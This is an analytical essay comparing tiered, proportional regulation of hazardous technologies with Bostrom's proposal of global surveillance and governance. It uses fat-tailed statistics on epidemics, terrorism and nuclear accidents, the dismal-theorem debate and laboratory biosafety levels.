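# Tiered and Proportional Governance of Hazardous Technologies as an Alternative to Global Preventive Control

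## Preventive control and the graduated alternative

Hazardous technologies range from those that can injure one careless user to those that could wreck civilization, and governments have mostly regulated the more dangerous ones more strictly. A laboratory that works with Ebola virus has to follow far stricter rules than one that works with baker's yeast. A graduated regime is a set of rules that get stricter as the expected harm becomes more severe, and it is tiered if the strictness rises in steps. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gave a reason to doubt that such rules will always be enough. Some future invention might put mass destruction within reach of so many people, or make it so tempting to states, that general protection would require both surveillance able to stop almost any forbidden act and a global authority able to bind every state.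 Preventive control here means the combination of the two.

The dispute is over whether graduated regimes could protect as well as preventive control with less danger. Bostrom concedes that the surveillance needed for preventive control would create "turnkey totalitarianism", with the risk that someone would use it to impose totalitarian rule. That risk gives nearly everyone a reason to hope for a milder alternative.

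### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (moderately harmful or mixed blessings). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since people can draw balls but cannot put them back.

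Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make, and only nine states have such weapons. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded colleagues to keep the method secret without revealing it to them. The secret would get out, and because glass and batteries are everywhere, people would start destroying cities.

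Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) gives cost figures that make the real history look less reassuring. At wholesale electricity prices, the energy in a one-kiloton explosion costs about $50,000. The American B83 bomb cost far less, at roughly $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars. Nuclear weapons stayed gray because they need a scarce ingredient, not because energy was an obstacle.

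Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point reach a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features. First, states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even where more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose the act. Second, the world has no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary widely. Many people and governments follow their own interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

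Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50 percent in global GDP lasting over a decade. As a share of humanity, 15 percent is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 percent or less. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction to mark the point at which the damage would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He thinks even people who distrust government surveillance would accept a great deal of it to avoid losses on that scale.

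A world can be vulnerable in four ways, which Bostrom labels Types 1, 2a, 2b and 0. In Type 1, destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual causes it, as with the glass-and-battery bomb. In Type 2a, a few powerful actors, usually states, gain both the ability to devastate civilization and an incentive to use it. His example is a hypothetical Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track and a first strike left the attacker almost unharmed, so each side's fear of the other could have started a nuclear war.

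In Type 2b, many people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons, and the damage adds up without any powerful actor. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, in which everyday driving and heating would have caused 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of the about three now forecast. Type 0 is a matter of bad luck. A technology carries a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated people go ahead because they believe the benefits outweigh the harms. One example would be a physics experiment that turned the planet into "strange matter". Analysts consider the chance of that negligible, though their analysis could be flawed.

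### How Bostrom arrives at preventive control

Bostrom argues by elimination. He considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restrict technology, change people's motives, police far more effectively, or govern globally. He then asks whether the first two, or a set of narrower measures, could make the other two unnecessary.

Stopping all technological development is not a workable option. He counts ideas and institutions as technology, so a general halt would require nearly ending invention everywhere, and permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing particular lines of work makes more sense. He would discourage laser isotope separation, a uranium enrichment method that could make bomb material easier to produce, and speed up protective work such as outbreak monitoring, so that defences are ready before the dangers arrive. But delay helps only if a defence is coming.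 If a technology permanently favours destruction over defence, slowing it only postpones the danger by some years.

Bostrom estimates that changing motives enough to halve the apocalyptic residual would cut Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to bring down civilization with a new technology. It might take one or thousands, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. His estimate can be reconstructed from the size of the residual. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, and one in a million is 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. The range from 1 to 8,000 spans 3.9 powers of ten. Halving the residual removes 0.3 of them (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3), which is just under 8 percent of the range.

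Altruism does not do much better against Type 2b. If a habit saved each person some fraction of their income but ruined civilization once half the world took it up, Bostrom guesses that a saving below 1 percent might tempt half the world. If people became altruistic enough to hold out until the saving reached 2 percent, they would avert only the disasters in which the gain lies between 1 and 2 percent. He is more hopeful about Type 2a, where friendlier attitudes in a handful of governments could matter a great deal, though he does not think such attitudes are easy to produce.

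Each of the narrower measures leaves a gap. Secrecy fails because other people rediscover the idea. Controlling materials and equipment works when an ingredient is scarce, and Bostrom calls it a great way to mitigate some gray-ball threats, but it cannot work when the ingredients are already widespread in the economy. Deterrence does not stop people who accept their own ruin, even if the police would catch every one of them. One laboratory's caution achieves little if a careless laboratory later does the same work.

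The remaining option is to stop the destructive act itself. For Type 1 vulnerabilities, this requires police who can intercept almost anyone who begins preparing mass destruction. In the version Bostrom imagines, the High-tech Panopticon, everyone wears a camera and a microphone. Such policing does not restrain the state that runs it, and another state may refuse to monitor its citizens, so he adds a global authority that can compel governments. He argues that the policing and the global authority together would stabilize most vulnerabilities and make it safe to continue inventing.

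Preventive control suits some of Bostrom's types of vulnerability much better than others. He sees no need for intensive surveillance to address severe global warming, because emissions build up slowly, governments can hold polluters to account afterwards, and it does not matter if a few get away. Preventive control would also do little about Type 0, where by definition the people in charge would have gone ahead even with good coordination. The case for watching everyone therefore rests mainly on Type 1, and the case for a global authority rests mainly on the behaviour of states.

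Bostrom also argues against waiting, because a surveillance system might have to exist before anyone knows what threat it is for. Decades of fear during the Cold War produced only limited nuclear disarmament, and a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. But a blogger might explain how anyone could turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon, which in a bad case would leave only hours or days to respond.

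Bostrom gives no overall verdict on surveillance or global governance, although people often read the paper as a manifesto for world government. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but finds it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He offers one reason in favour of both measures, whose strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He also lists dangers, including despots whom nobody could overthrow and a world government captured by a pernicious ideology.

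He also suggests that anyone who acted on the worry should probably start small. Laboratories could run background checks on staff. Governments could use licences to discourage amateur genetic engineering, and suppliers could check who their customers are. A few closely monitored firms could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so fewer people would own the machines. A graduated regime would ordinarily include all these measures, but he cautions that they cover only special subsets of scenarios, and perhaps only for a while.

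### The graduated reply

Defenders of graduated regimes can take those partial measures and make a general policy of them. Put as an argument, their reply has four premises:

1. Harms come in degrees, and most hazardous technologies are gray balls.
2. People can recognize most hazards early enough to sort them by severity.
3. Precautions can rise with severity, far enough to contain the worst hazards.
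4. Universal control costs too much for the risk that then remains.

If all four premises hold, the world should sort hazards by severity and regulate each accordingly, and it does not need to watch everyone. Bostrom would readily grant the first premise, since his urn contains many gray balls. The fourth depends heavily on the third, because how well the precautions work determines how much risk remains. That risk may also be larger than it looks if a few extreme events account for most of the expected harm.

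Bostrom's critics support less of this argument than one might expect. Nielsen leans towards the fourth premise without endorsing it. He takes the hypothesis seriously, but writes of Bostrom's remedy that it is "certainly not at all clear any benefit is worth the cost". He suspects that there are other solutions but does not yet say which. He does not reject surveillance altogether, and wonders whether someone could design a form of it, with very strong guarantees, that suppressed catastrophic risks and left people at least as free as they are today.

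On early recognition, though, Nielsen supplies some of the best evidence against the graduated alternative. Admiral William Leahy, the senior American military officer of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well. He said of the atomic bomb, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Nielsen points out that before nuclear physics, the idea that two small lumps of inert metal could destroy a city was absurd. He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains thinly coated in oxide. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but once they understood the chemistry, any of them could start one that consumed everything in its path. Nielsen has run only basic checks on the chemistry, so the planet is only an illustration. Leahy, however, was a real expert of the kind a government would have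 asked to sort technologies by hazard.

Nielsen also argues that a technology's danger depends on its surroundings. Fire is much easier to live with where there are fire-retardant materials, fire brigades and building laws. He returned to the example in a February 2026 essay, *Which Future?*. In a passage quoted in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future* (nescio13, 2026), he says that societies handle fire by rearranging the world around the match with materials, surveillance and institutions, rather than by making matches "safe". This gives the third premise some support, since a fire code is a form of regulation very far from a panopticon. It also means that the severity of a hazard can change while the technology stays the same.

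In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a paper on the PhilSci Archive, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues by contrast that researchers could identify black balls while they are still in the urn. He thinks the urn metaphor is misleading because it makes invention look random. In his view, every technology grows out of neighbouring ones through steps that engineers can explain, so researchers could draw up a "tech tree", a map of possible technologies and their connections, and use it to find the dangerous ones. He compares the task to car repair, which looks hopeless to a driver but is routine for a mechanic with a good mental picture of the engine. In reply to critics who say the map would be too complex, he cites past experts who declared things impossible, such as Orville Wright, who said that no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris.

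But if Wright could misjudge aircraft so badly, a panel of experts could also misjudge which branch of the tree is lethal. Ćirković can point to methods, including a way of combining several forecasting techniques that other researchers have applied to the aerospace industry, but he admits that the comprehensive map is far off. The second premise requires only enough warning, in most cases, to put a hazard in roughly the right tier, which takes much less than a complete map.

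Ćirković also strengthens the fourth premise by arguing that surveillance might enlarge the apocalyptic residual, a possibility Bostrom does not consider. If creeping totalitarianism radicalizes people, preventive control would create some of the attackers it is meant to stop. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is not evidence of how large the effect is, and Ćirković offers no estimate. He presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's framework and allows that, in an unlucky world, something like the panopticon could still be necessary.

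*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* opposes preventive control more harshly, arguing that a global surveillance state would do more harm than good even for someone who cared only about existential risk. The essay thus holds the fourth premise in its strongest form, but it is close to hostile to the second and third. It argues that the effects of future technology are very hard to predict, and that governments would steer technology badly even if they could predict them. Almost every country has farm subsidies, for example, though economists have known for centuries that they are wasteful. The essay favours leaving most choices about technology to individuals and relying on fast progress to produce countermeasures such as vaccines and protective equipment, though it allows that somewhat stricter policing of the riskiest technologies could bring easy gains.

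Commenters on the essay objected that it overstates what Bostrom recommends, and its author conceded some loose language. They also objected that the case for speed overlooks the difficulty of deploying an antidote after it is discovered. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while the defence has to work everywhere and all the time. The author answered by defining an antidote as something powerful and cheap enough to counter the danger if both appear together, such as a vaccine at $1 a dose against a virus that costs $5 per infection. The claim then survives the objection, but it no longer gives any reason to expect that such antidotes will exist. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic because some future technologies may be much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against.

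The critics agree that the drawbacks of universal control outweigh its benefits, or at least might, but they disagree about whether anyone can identify the hazards in time. Hardly any of them defends the third premise, that precautions can be made strict enough to contain the worst hazards. Any support for it has to come from the record of regimes that already scale precautions to the hazard.

### Moderate harm, many times over

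Even the first premise supports the graduated reply less than it seems to. Bostrom's Type 1 covers both technologies that make it moderately easy to cause extreme harm and technologies that make it extremely easy to cause moderate harm. In one of his examples, five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear device. Most cities would probably survive, and the technology might not count as a civilizational vulnerability. If the same five people could instead spend the year producing and releasing a pathogen that killed billions, civilization would probably be gone within a few years. If one person could make a city-destroying bomb alone, no single user could bring down civilization, but hundreds acting separately could.

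A regime that sorts hazards by the damage of a single incident could misclassify the last case. Bostrom's one person in a million amounts to 8,000 people worldwide, and his threshold of 15 percent of the world's population is 1.2 billion deaths. If each of the 8,000 succeeded once, they would reach that threshold by killing only 150,000 people each. A technology that destructive per use might look like a candidate for a middle tier. To place it correctly, regulators would have to multiply the harm of one act by the number of people able and willing to commit it.

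The same arithmetic partly supports the graduated reply. Suppose a set of precautions stopped 99 of every 100 attempts. Of 8,000 bombers, 80 would get through and kill 12 million people, which would be horrifying but is a hundredth of Bostrom's threshold. The same precautions would be nearly worthless against the pathogen, because one success is enough. Imperfect measures can therefore contain a black ball that works through many moderate harms, provided they work at all when the ingredients are common, but one that works through a single extreme harm requires near-perfect measures.

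A graduated regime must therefore pass four tests to replace preventive control. First, it must sort technologies correctly by hazard, which is difficult even for specialists with strong incentives to get it right. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. Surveillance has the same problem, since the people watching have to know what a dangerous act looks like.

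The regime also needs sufficient precautions in each tier, and those in the top tier must work on people whom no penalty can deter. It must cover every actor who could do the damage. American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must vet the staff who have access to them, but Bostrom notes that without global coordination a bad actor can look for a laxer country, and for the worst hazards one such country might be enough. Finally, as tools get cheaper and knowledge spreads, a hazard that belongs in a low tier today may belong in a higher one next year, and regulators have to move it up before somebody uses it.

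## How fat-tailed harm changes the calculation

How much damage results from putting a hazard in the wrong tier depends on how harm is spread across events of different sizes. Falls from ladders kill many people every year, but no single fall kills many, so last year's total is a good guide to next year's. One epidemic can kill more people than hundreds of others together, so even a long run of small epidemics is weak evidence about how deadly later ones will be. Statisticians call a distribution like that of epidemic deaths fat-tailed.

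### Power-law tails

The standard model of a fat tail is a power law, in which the chance that an event exceeds size x is proportional to x to the power −α:

P(X > x) ∝ x⁻ᵅ

The tail exponent α sets how quickly events become rarer as they get larger, and a lower α means a fatter tail. Events ten times as large are about a third as common if α is 0.5, a tenth as common if α is 1, and about a thirtieth as common if α is 1.5.

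Each tenfold increase in harm per event divides the frequency by 10ᵅ. When α is above 1, frequency falls faster than harm grows, so the mean is finite. When α is 1 or less, each tenfold step contributes at least as much to the mean as the one before, so the mean is infinite. The variance depends on the square of the harm, which grows a hundredfold with each step, so it is infinite whenever α is 2 or less. If α is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite, but the average of observed events approaches it slowly and jumps whenever a very large event occurs.

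The world's population caps the death toll of any accident, so the mean and variance are finite whatever α is. But *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) points out that this cap is so far above any recorded toll that capped and uncapped distributions produce practically the same data. The historical average therefore remains unreliable. For pandemics, according to *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), the mean lies so far out in the tail that people almost never observe it.

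### A worked example

Suppose that deaths per event follow a power law between a lower limit L of 1,000 and an upper limit H of 8 billion, roughly everyone alive. Regulators reserve the top tier for events that kill more than T, which is 1 million. The top tier's shares are then:

share of events = (T⁻ᵅ − H⁻ᵅ) / (L⁻ᵅ − H⁻ᵅ)

share of expected deaths = (H¹⁻ᵅ − T¹⁻ᵅ) / (H¹⁻ᵅ − L¹⁻ᵅ)

At α = 1 the second formula gives zero divided by zero, and the share of deaths is ln(H/T) / ln(H/L) instead. At α = 0.5 it needs only square roots: (89,443 − 1,000) / (89,443 − 32), or 99 percent. For the average toll, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, a statistical study of nuclear accidents, give the mean of a capped power law:

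average = α/(α − 1) × (L¹⁻ᵅ − H¹⁻ᵅ) / (L⁻ᵅ − H⁻ᵅ)

At α = 1 this too breaks down, and the average is very nearly L × ln(H/L).

| Tail exponent α | Top tier's share of events | Top tier's share of expected deaths | Average deaths per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 99% | 2.8 million |
| 1 | 0.1% | 57% | 16,000 |
| 1.5 | 0.003% | 3% | 3,000 |

At α = 0.5, a regulator could ignore the smallest 97 of every 100 events and still address nearly all the expected deaths. If α were 1.5, the same regulator would address only 3 percent of expected deaths and would do better to work on ordinary accidents.

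The example also shows that a historical average can badly understate expected harm. With α = 0.5, there is a 53 percent chance that a record of 20 events includes none that killed more than a million people. The average toll in a record without an event that large would be about 32,000, while the true average is about 90 times higher.

### Estimates from past disasters

Cirillo and Taleb collected 72 epidemics from 429 BC to 2020, each with more than 1,000 deaths. They rescaled the tolls to remove the upper limit set by population size, fitted a power-law tail to the roughly one-third of epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, and converted the result back to a world with a finite population. Their estimate corresponds to a tail exponent α of about 0.62. It stayed below 1 when they randomly altered every death toll by up to 20 percent, and dropping up to seven epidemics did not change the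 conclusion. They estimated an average toll of 20.1 million for epidemics above the 200,000-death threshold, compared with 13.9 million in the raw record.

The estimate is much less precise than those checks suggest. Cirillo and Taleb report the inverse of α as 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52. The conventional 95 percent interval for α is therefore about 0.4 to 1.7, which covers all three rows of the table.

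Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, also doubts that the data follow a power law. He fitted the same 72 epidemics with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. The log-normal has a finite mean even without a cap, and simulated data from it looked just like the real record. A power law described the data as well as the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics. The fitted α also rose with the death toll chosen as the start of the tail, starting from 0.344 at 33,000 deaths, so the data do not support any single value.

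This disagreement matters less for a tiered regime than it seems to, because the top tier accounts for nearly all deaths on either view. In Cirillo and Taleb's list, the 14 epidemics that killed more than a million people account for about 97 percent of all recorded deaths, and the Black Death alone accounts for 39 percent. Under Corral's fitted log-normal, capped at 8 billion deaths, epidemics that kill more than a million still account for about 99 percent of expected deaths. Cirillo and Taleb's list also illustrates how fast a toll can change, because its figure for Covid-19, 133,500 deaths, dates from April 2020.

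*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) used more cases than the first study over a shorter period. It covers 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, with known death tolls and durations for 182. It measures intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of world population, and finds an α of 0.71 across almost four orders of magnitude. Random errors of up to 50 percent in each observation made little difference. This α can't be used in the formulas above because it describes intensity rather than total deaths, but it indicates a similarly fat tail.

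Marani and colleagues also found that the distribution of epidemic intensity held steady over the centuries, while the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu was a once-in-91-years event when it struck and is a once-in-400-years event now. If diseases began to emerge three times as often, the interval would fall to 127 years. The danger can therefore rise or fall substantially even if α stays the same.

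Terrorism has a thinner tail. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, analysed 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and fitted a power law to those that killed at least ten people. Their exponent of 2.4 is for the probability density. The tail exponent α is one lower, about 1.4, so the mean is finite even without a cap, but the variance is infinite.

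Clauset and Woodard then removed the attack on New York of 11 September 2001, which killed 2,749 people by their count, and used the remaining attacks to estimate how likely one of that size had been. The next largest attack had killed about 500. Power-law models gave a 30 to 35 percent chance of at least one such attack over the 40 years, and a log-normal model gave 11 percent. The data could not show which model was right, but the attack was not extremely unlikely under any of them. Paddock (2013), introducing the published debate on the paper in *Editorial*, notes that other statisticians questioned whether attacks are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Clauset and Woodard also doubt that this holds over long periods.

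For nuclear power, Wheatley and colleagues compiled 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014 and expressed the damage in 2013 dollars, counting each death as $6 million. Among accidents after 1980 that cost at least $20 million, α was about 0.55. Fukushima alone caused nearly 60 percent of the damage in the whole database. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) calculates that in a pure power law a share that large corresponds to an α of 0.4. The four largest releases of radiation also cluster well above the line extrapolated from smaller accidents. Wheatley and colleagues call such events "dragon-kings" and suspect that past a certain point an accident runs out of control.

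Their estimate also depends heavily on the cap, the largest loss assumed to be possible. If Fukushima is the worst that can happen, the expected damage is about $1.5 billion a year. If the worst case is ten times as costly, the figure is about $5.5 billion.

### Technologies with no accident record

Nobody can estimate a tail exponent for a new technology that has not yet caused any accidents, and the existing estimates help only if it would do harm by a similar mechanism. For harms that spread, though, there is a simple reason to expect a fat tail. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, observes that an epidemic can have a fat-tailed death toll even when its growth rate is thin-tailed. Suppose the growth rate follows an exponential distribution, so that the chance of exceeding any given rate r is e⁻ᶜʳ for some constant c. An outbreak that starts with L deaths and grows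 unchecked at rate r for a time t reaches L × eʳᵗ deaths. The chance that it passes x deaths is then (x/L) to the power −c/t, a power law with α = c/t. The longer the outbreak runs unchecked, the lower α becomes.

The derivation suggests testing whether harm can propagate, as Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) propose in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Total harm is predictable when accidents are local and independent, but if one failure can set off others, as in the financial crash of 2008, a single event can account for most of the total. Engineers can often tell which case applies without an accident record, by studying how the parts of a system connect.

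These estimates of α are a poor guide to the harm that hazardous technologies could cause. Marani and colleagues excluded epidemics that vaccines or treatments had ended, and everything after 1945, so their α describes natural diseases with little modern medicine to stop them. A person who designs a pathogen chooses its severity rather than drawing it at random from nature. The terrorism data reflect the policing of the time and include too few chemical and biological attacks to show much about how large such attacks could be. A regulator can reasonably infer that a self-spreading hazard has a fat tail, but not whether α is 0.5 or 1. In the worked example, that is the difference between 99 and 57 percent of expected deaths. Either figure justifies a strict top tier, but the gap is too wide to settle how much to spend on it.

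### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that ignorance alone fattens the tails of a probability distribution. He asked how much consumption people should give up today to secure one extra unit in the future, which is worth more the poorer the future turns out to be. If the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve whose spread is known, the answer is finite, and economists routinely use the resulting formula.

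But someone has to estimate the spread from limited data, and allowing for that uncertainty turns the bell curve into a distribution with power-law tails. More data or better prior knowledge raises the exponent and thins the tails, but no finite amount restores the bell curve. The value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially with the size of the fall in the logarithm of consumption. That growth always eventually exceeds the power-law decline in probability, so the amount people should give up is infinite.

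To avoid relying on the infinity, Weitzman put a floor under consumption. He tied it to the value society places on its own survival, a measure modeled on the "value of a statistical life" that regulators use to weigh safety measures. With a level of risk aversion typical in economics, valuing survival at 100 times annual consumption per person puts the floor at about 1 percent of today's consumption, and valuing it at 1,000 times puts the floor at about 0.1 percent. His dismal theorem is that, for any given amount of data, the sum people should give up today grows without limit as the value of survival grows. A cost-benefit analysis of a potentially unlimited catastrophe then depends mostly on the value of survival, which nobody knows. Weitzman called this a "generalized precautionary principle". He thought the only legitimate way to avoid it was to have strong prior knowledge that total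 damage is limited.

William Nordhaus of Yale, a pioneer of climate economics, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions are too narrow to cover many uncertain situations. He developed the reply in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). A planner deciding how far from a fault line to allow building might first consider only earthquakes likely within a century, then rarer and rarer ones. In most cases the safe distance stops growing after a few rounds. The tail would make analysis impossible only if that distance kept growing forever. A fat tail is not enough to cause this unless it is very fat or people are extremely averse to risk.

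His evidence came from economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail exponent was about 4.2 for these collapses and about 2.4 for the very worst of them. He calculated that even with an exponent of 3, the theorem would apply only if risk aversion were at least twice the level Weitzman used. National collapses are an imperfect stand-in for a global one, though, because other countries could still trade and send aid.

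Nordhaus also objected to the assumption that utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. That assumption implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. He added that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing can prevent the worst asteroid impact, its infinite expected loss should not affect anyone's decisions.

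Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already answered the first version of that critique. He cared less about the mathematics than about the idea that results depend on guesses about extremes. Nordhaus had criticized a utility function used in his own climate models, and Weitzman took this as further proof that such models depend on arbitrary choices. *Testing the dismal theorem* estimated how fat the tails are in three climate-economy models' figures for the harm from carbon emissions. Two of the models did not support the theorem, while the third did at low discount rates. A wider set of published estimates gave it qualified support.

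Nordhaus's argument about infinity is stronger than Weitzman's, but the worked example still shows the sensitivity that worried Weitzman. At α = 0.5 the average toll grows with the square root of the cap, so counting the loss of all future generations as 100 times worse than 8 billion deaths would raise the average about tenfold. Nordhaus's remark about policy is more useful to a regulator, who only needs to know how much of the expected harm a stricter precaution would prevent.

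### Risks of ruin

Taleb and colleagues go further and exempt some risks from cost-benefit analysis. They start from the mathematics of gambling. If each exposure to a hazard carries a chance p of total and irreversible loss, the chance of ruin after n exposures is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of ruin is 63 percent after 10,000 exposures and more than 99 percent after 50,000. Each exposure looks reasonable on its own, but a society that keeps accepting them is almost certain to be ruined.

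They add that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. They would therefore forbid any activity that could cause global, irreversible harm unless its proponents show that it is almost certainly safe. They apply this rule only to such activities. They exclude nuclear energy because they consider its harm comparatively limited and well understood, but include genetically modified organisms because these can spread.

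This is a graduated regime with two tiers. A technology enters the upper tier, which is close to prohibition, if its harm can spread and become irreversible. This test avoids some of the difficulty of estimating exponents, but the regime then depends entirely on judging whether a technology meets it, and the treatment of genetically modified crops shows how contestable that judgment can be.

Nordhaus's asteroid objection applies to Taleb and colleagues as much as to Weitzman, because an infinite harm would justify ruinous spending against absurdly small risks. Taleb and colleagues answer that some risks are effectively zero, since the Earth has survived billions of years of natural variation. That helps with asteroids, but a new technology has no such history, so someone still has to decide how small a probability can be ignored.

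Forbidding a technology can also carry a risk of ruin. Weitzman asked how to weigh the fat tail of climate change against the fat tails of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering, and admitted that he did not know. If both choices have an infinite expected loss, a rule that compares expected losses cannot rank them.

Ruin also need not be certain if the risk keeps falling. Suppose the chance starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves with each exposure. The total chance of ruin never exceeds 2 in 10,000, however many exposures follow. The argument therefore does not prove that every ruinous risk is intolerable. It shows that regulators should add up the risk from all the activities they permit over time, because a licence that looks safe on its own may be one of 50,000.

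### Concentrating precautions, and the price of a misplaced hazard

When harm is fat-tailed, precautions do the most good against the largest events. In the worked example with α = 0.5, halving the number of events above a million deaths would avert 49 percent of all expected deaths, while preventing every smaller event would avert about 1 percent. Dutch engineers used the same reasoning when they designed the country's sea defences for the highest water levels rather than the average.

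The history of nuclear safety shows the danger of relying on accident counts. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry introduced better simulators, risk models and emergency procedures. In Wheatley and colleagues' data, the median damage among accidents above $20 million fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail became much fatter. A regulator who watched only the typical accident would have seen improvement. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the new safety measures may have suppressed moderate accidents but led to occasional larger ones. Better reporting of small accidents may also explain part of the shift, and the cause cannot be determined from the data.

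The concentration of harm also makes sorting errors dangerous. Suppose 1,000 hazards belong in the top tier, and that without precautions each would have a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of causing an event that kills more than a million people. With α = 0.5, such events kill 89 million people on average. If top-tier precautions stop all but 1 in 10,000 of these events and low-tier precautions stop 9 in 10, the expected toll with perfect sorting is about 890 deaths a year.

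If regulators mistakenly put one of the 1,000 top-tier hazards in the low tier, that hazard alone would be expected to kill about 890 people a year, as many as the other 999 together. At the $6 million per death that Wheatley and colleagues use, the error costs about $5.4 billion a year. Even perfect precautions in the top tier would not reduce that loss. With α = 1.5, the average top-tier event kills 3 million people, and the same error costs about $180 million a year.

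The opposite error costs much less. A hazard that belongs in the low tier kills about 32,000 people in an average event when α is 0.5. Putting it in the top tier by mistake still prevents expected deaths valued at about $2 million a year. If top-tier precautions cost an extra $10 million a year, the mistake wastes about $8 million a year. On these invented but not outlandish figures, a regulator should put a hazard whose tier is uncertain in the top tier whenever the chance that it belongs there exceeds about 1 in 660.

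A regulator who followed that rule could fill the top tier with hundreds of ordinary hazards for every extreme one, and would lose much of the benefit of concentrating on the worst. Better information is the solution, and it is worth a great deal of money because each mistake costs $5.4 billion a year.

Even correct sorting helps little if the highest tier covers too wide a range. The International Nuclear Event Scale grades accidents from 1 to 7, and each level is supposed to be about ten times as severe as the one below. The scale is used for communication, not to set precautions, but it has the same structure as a tiered regime. Wheatley and colleagues found that damage rose less than threefold per level and that levels 3 and 4 did not differ detectably. Fukushima received the maximum score of 7, but a score consistent with its damage would have been between 10 and 11.

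## Biosafety levels: matching laboratory precautions to the pathogen

Microbiologists also grade danger in numbered steps, but their grades determine what precautions people must take. Before working with a microbe, researchers look up its risk group, a number from 1 to 4 that reflects how severe a disease it causes, how easily it spreads and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. They then assess the planned work and choose a biosafety level, also from 1 to 4. Each higher level adds precautions to those of the level below.

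| Number | Typical agents in the risk group | Main additions at the biosafety level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless to healthy adults, such as baker's yeast | Handwashing, no food or drink, work on an open bench |
| 2 | Disease that is rarely serious and often preventable or treatable, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted access, ventilated safety cabinets for work that could splash or create a mist |
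| 3 | Serious or deadly disease that may be treatable, such as plague | Cabinets for all open work with the agent, two sets of doors, air that flows inward |
| 4 | Serious or deadly disease that usually has no treatment, such as Marburg virus | Sealed cabinets or air-supplied suits, an isolated zone or building, filtered exhaust, a shower on leaving |

### One virus at several levels

A pathogen's risk group often matches the biosafety level of the work done with it, but it need not. American officials put the virus that causes Covid-19 in Risk Group 3 because it could kill and spread easily, and no vaccine existed in early 2020. But a rapid test for the virus does not need a laboratory, and a PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material, usually takes place at BSL-2. Growing the virus requires BSL-3 because this produces large amounts of live virus. The World Health Organization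 (WHO) uses Covid-19 as an example of matching precautions to the procedure as well as the pathogen.

A microbe's risk group can also change when a new vaccine or drug makes infection less dangerous, even though the microbe stays the same. Nielsen made the same point about fire, whose danger also depends on its surroundings.

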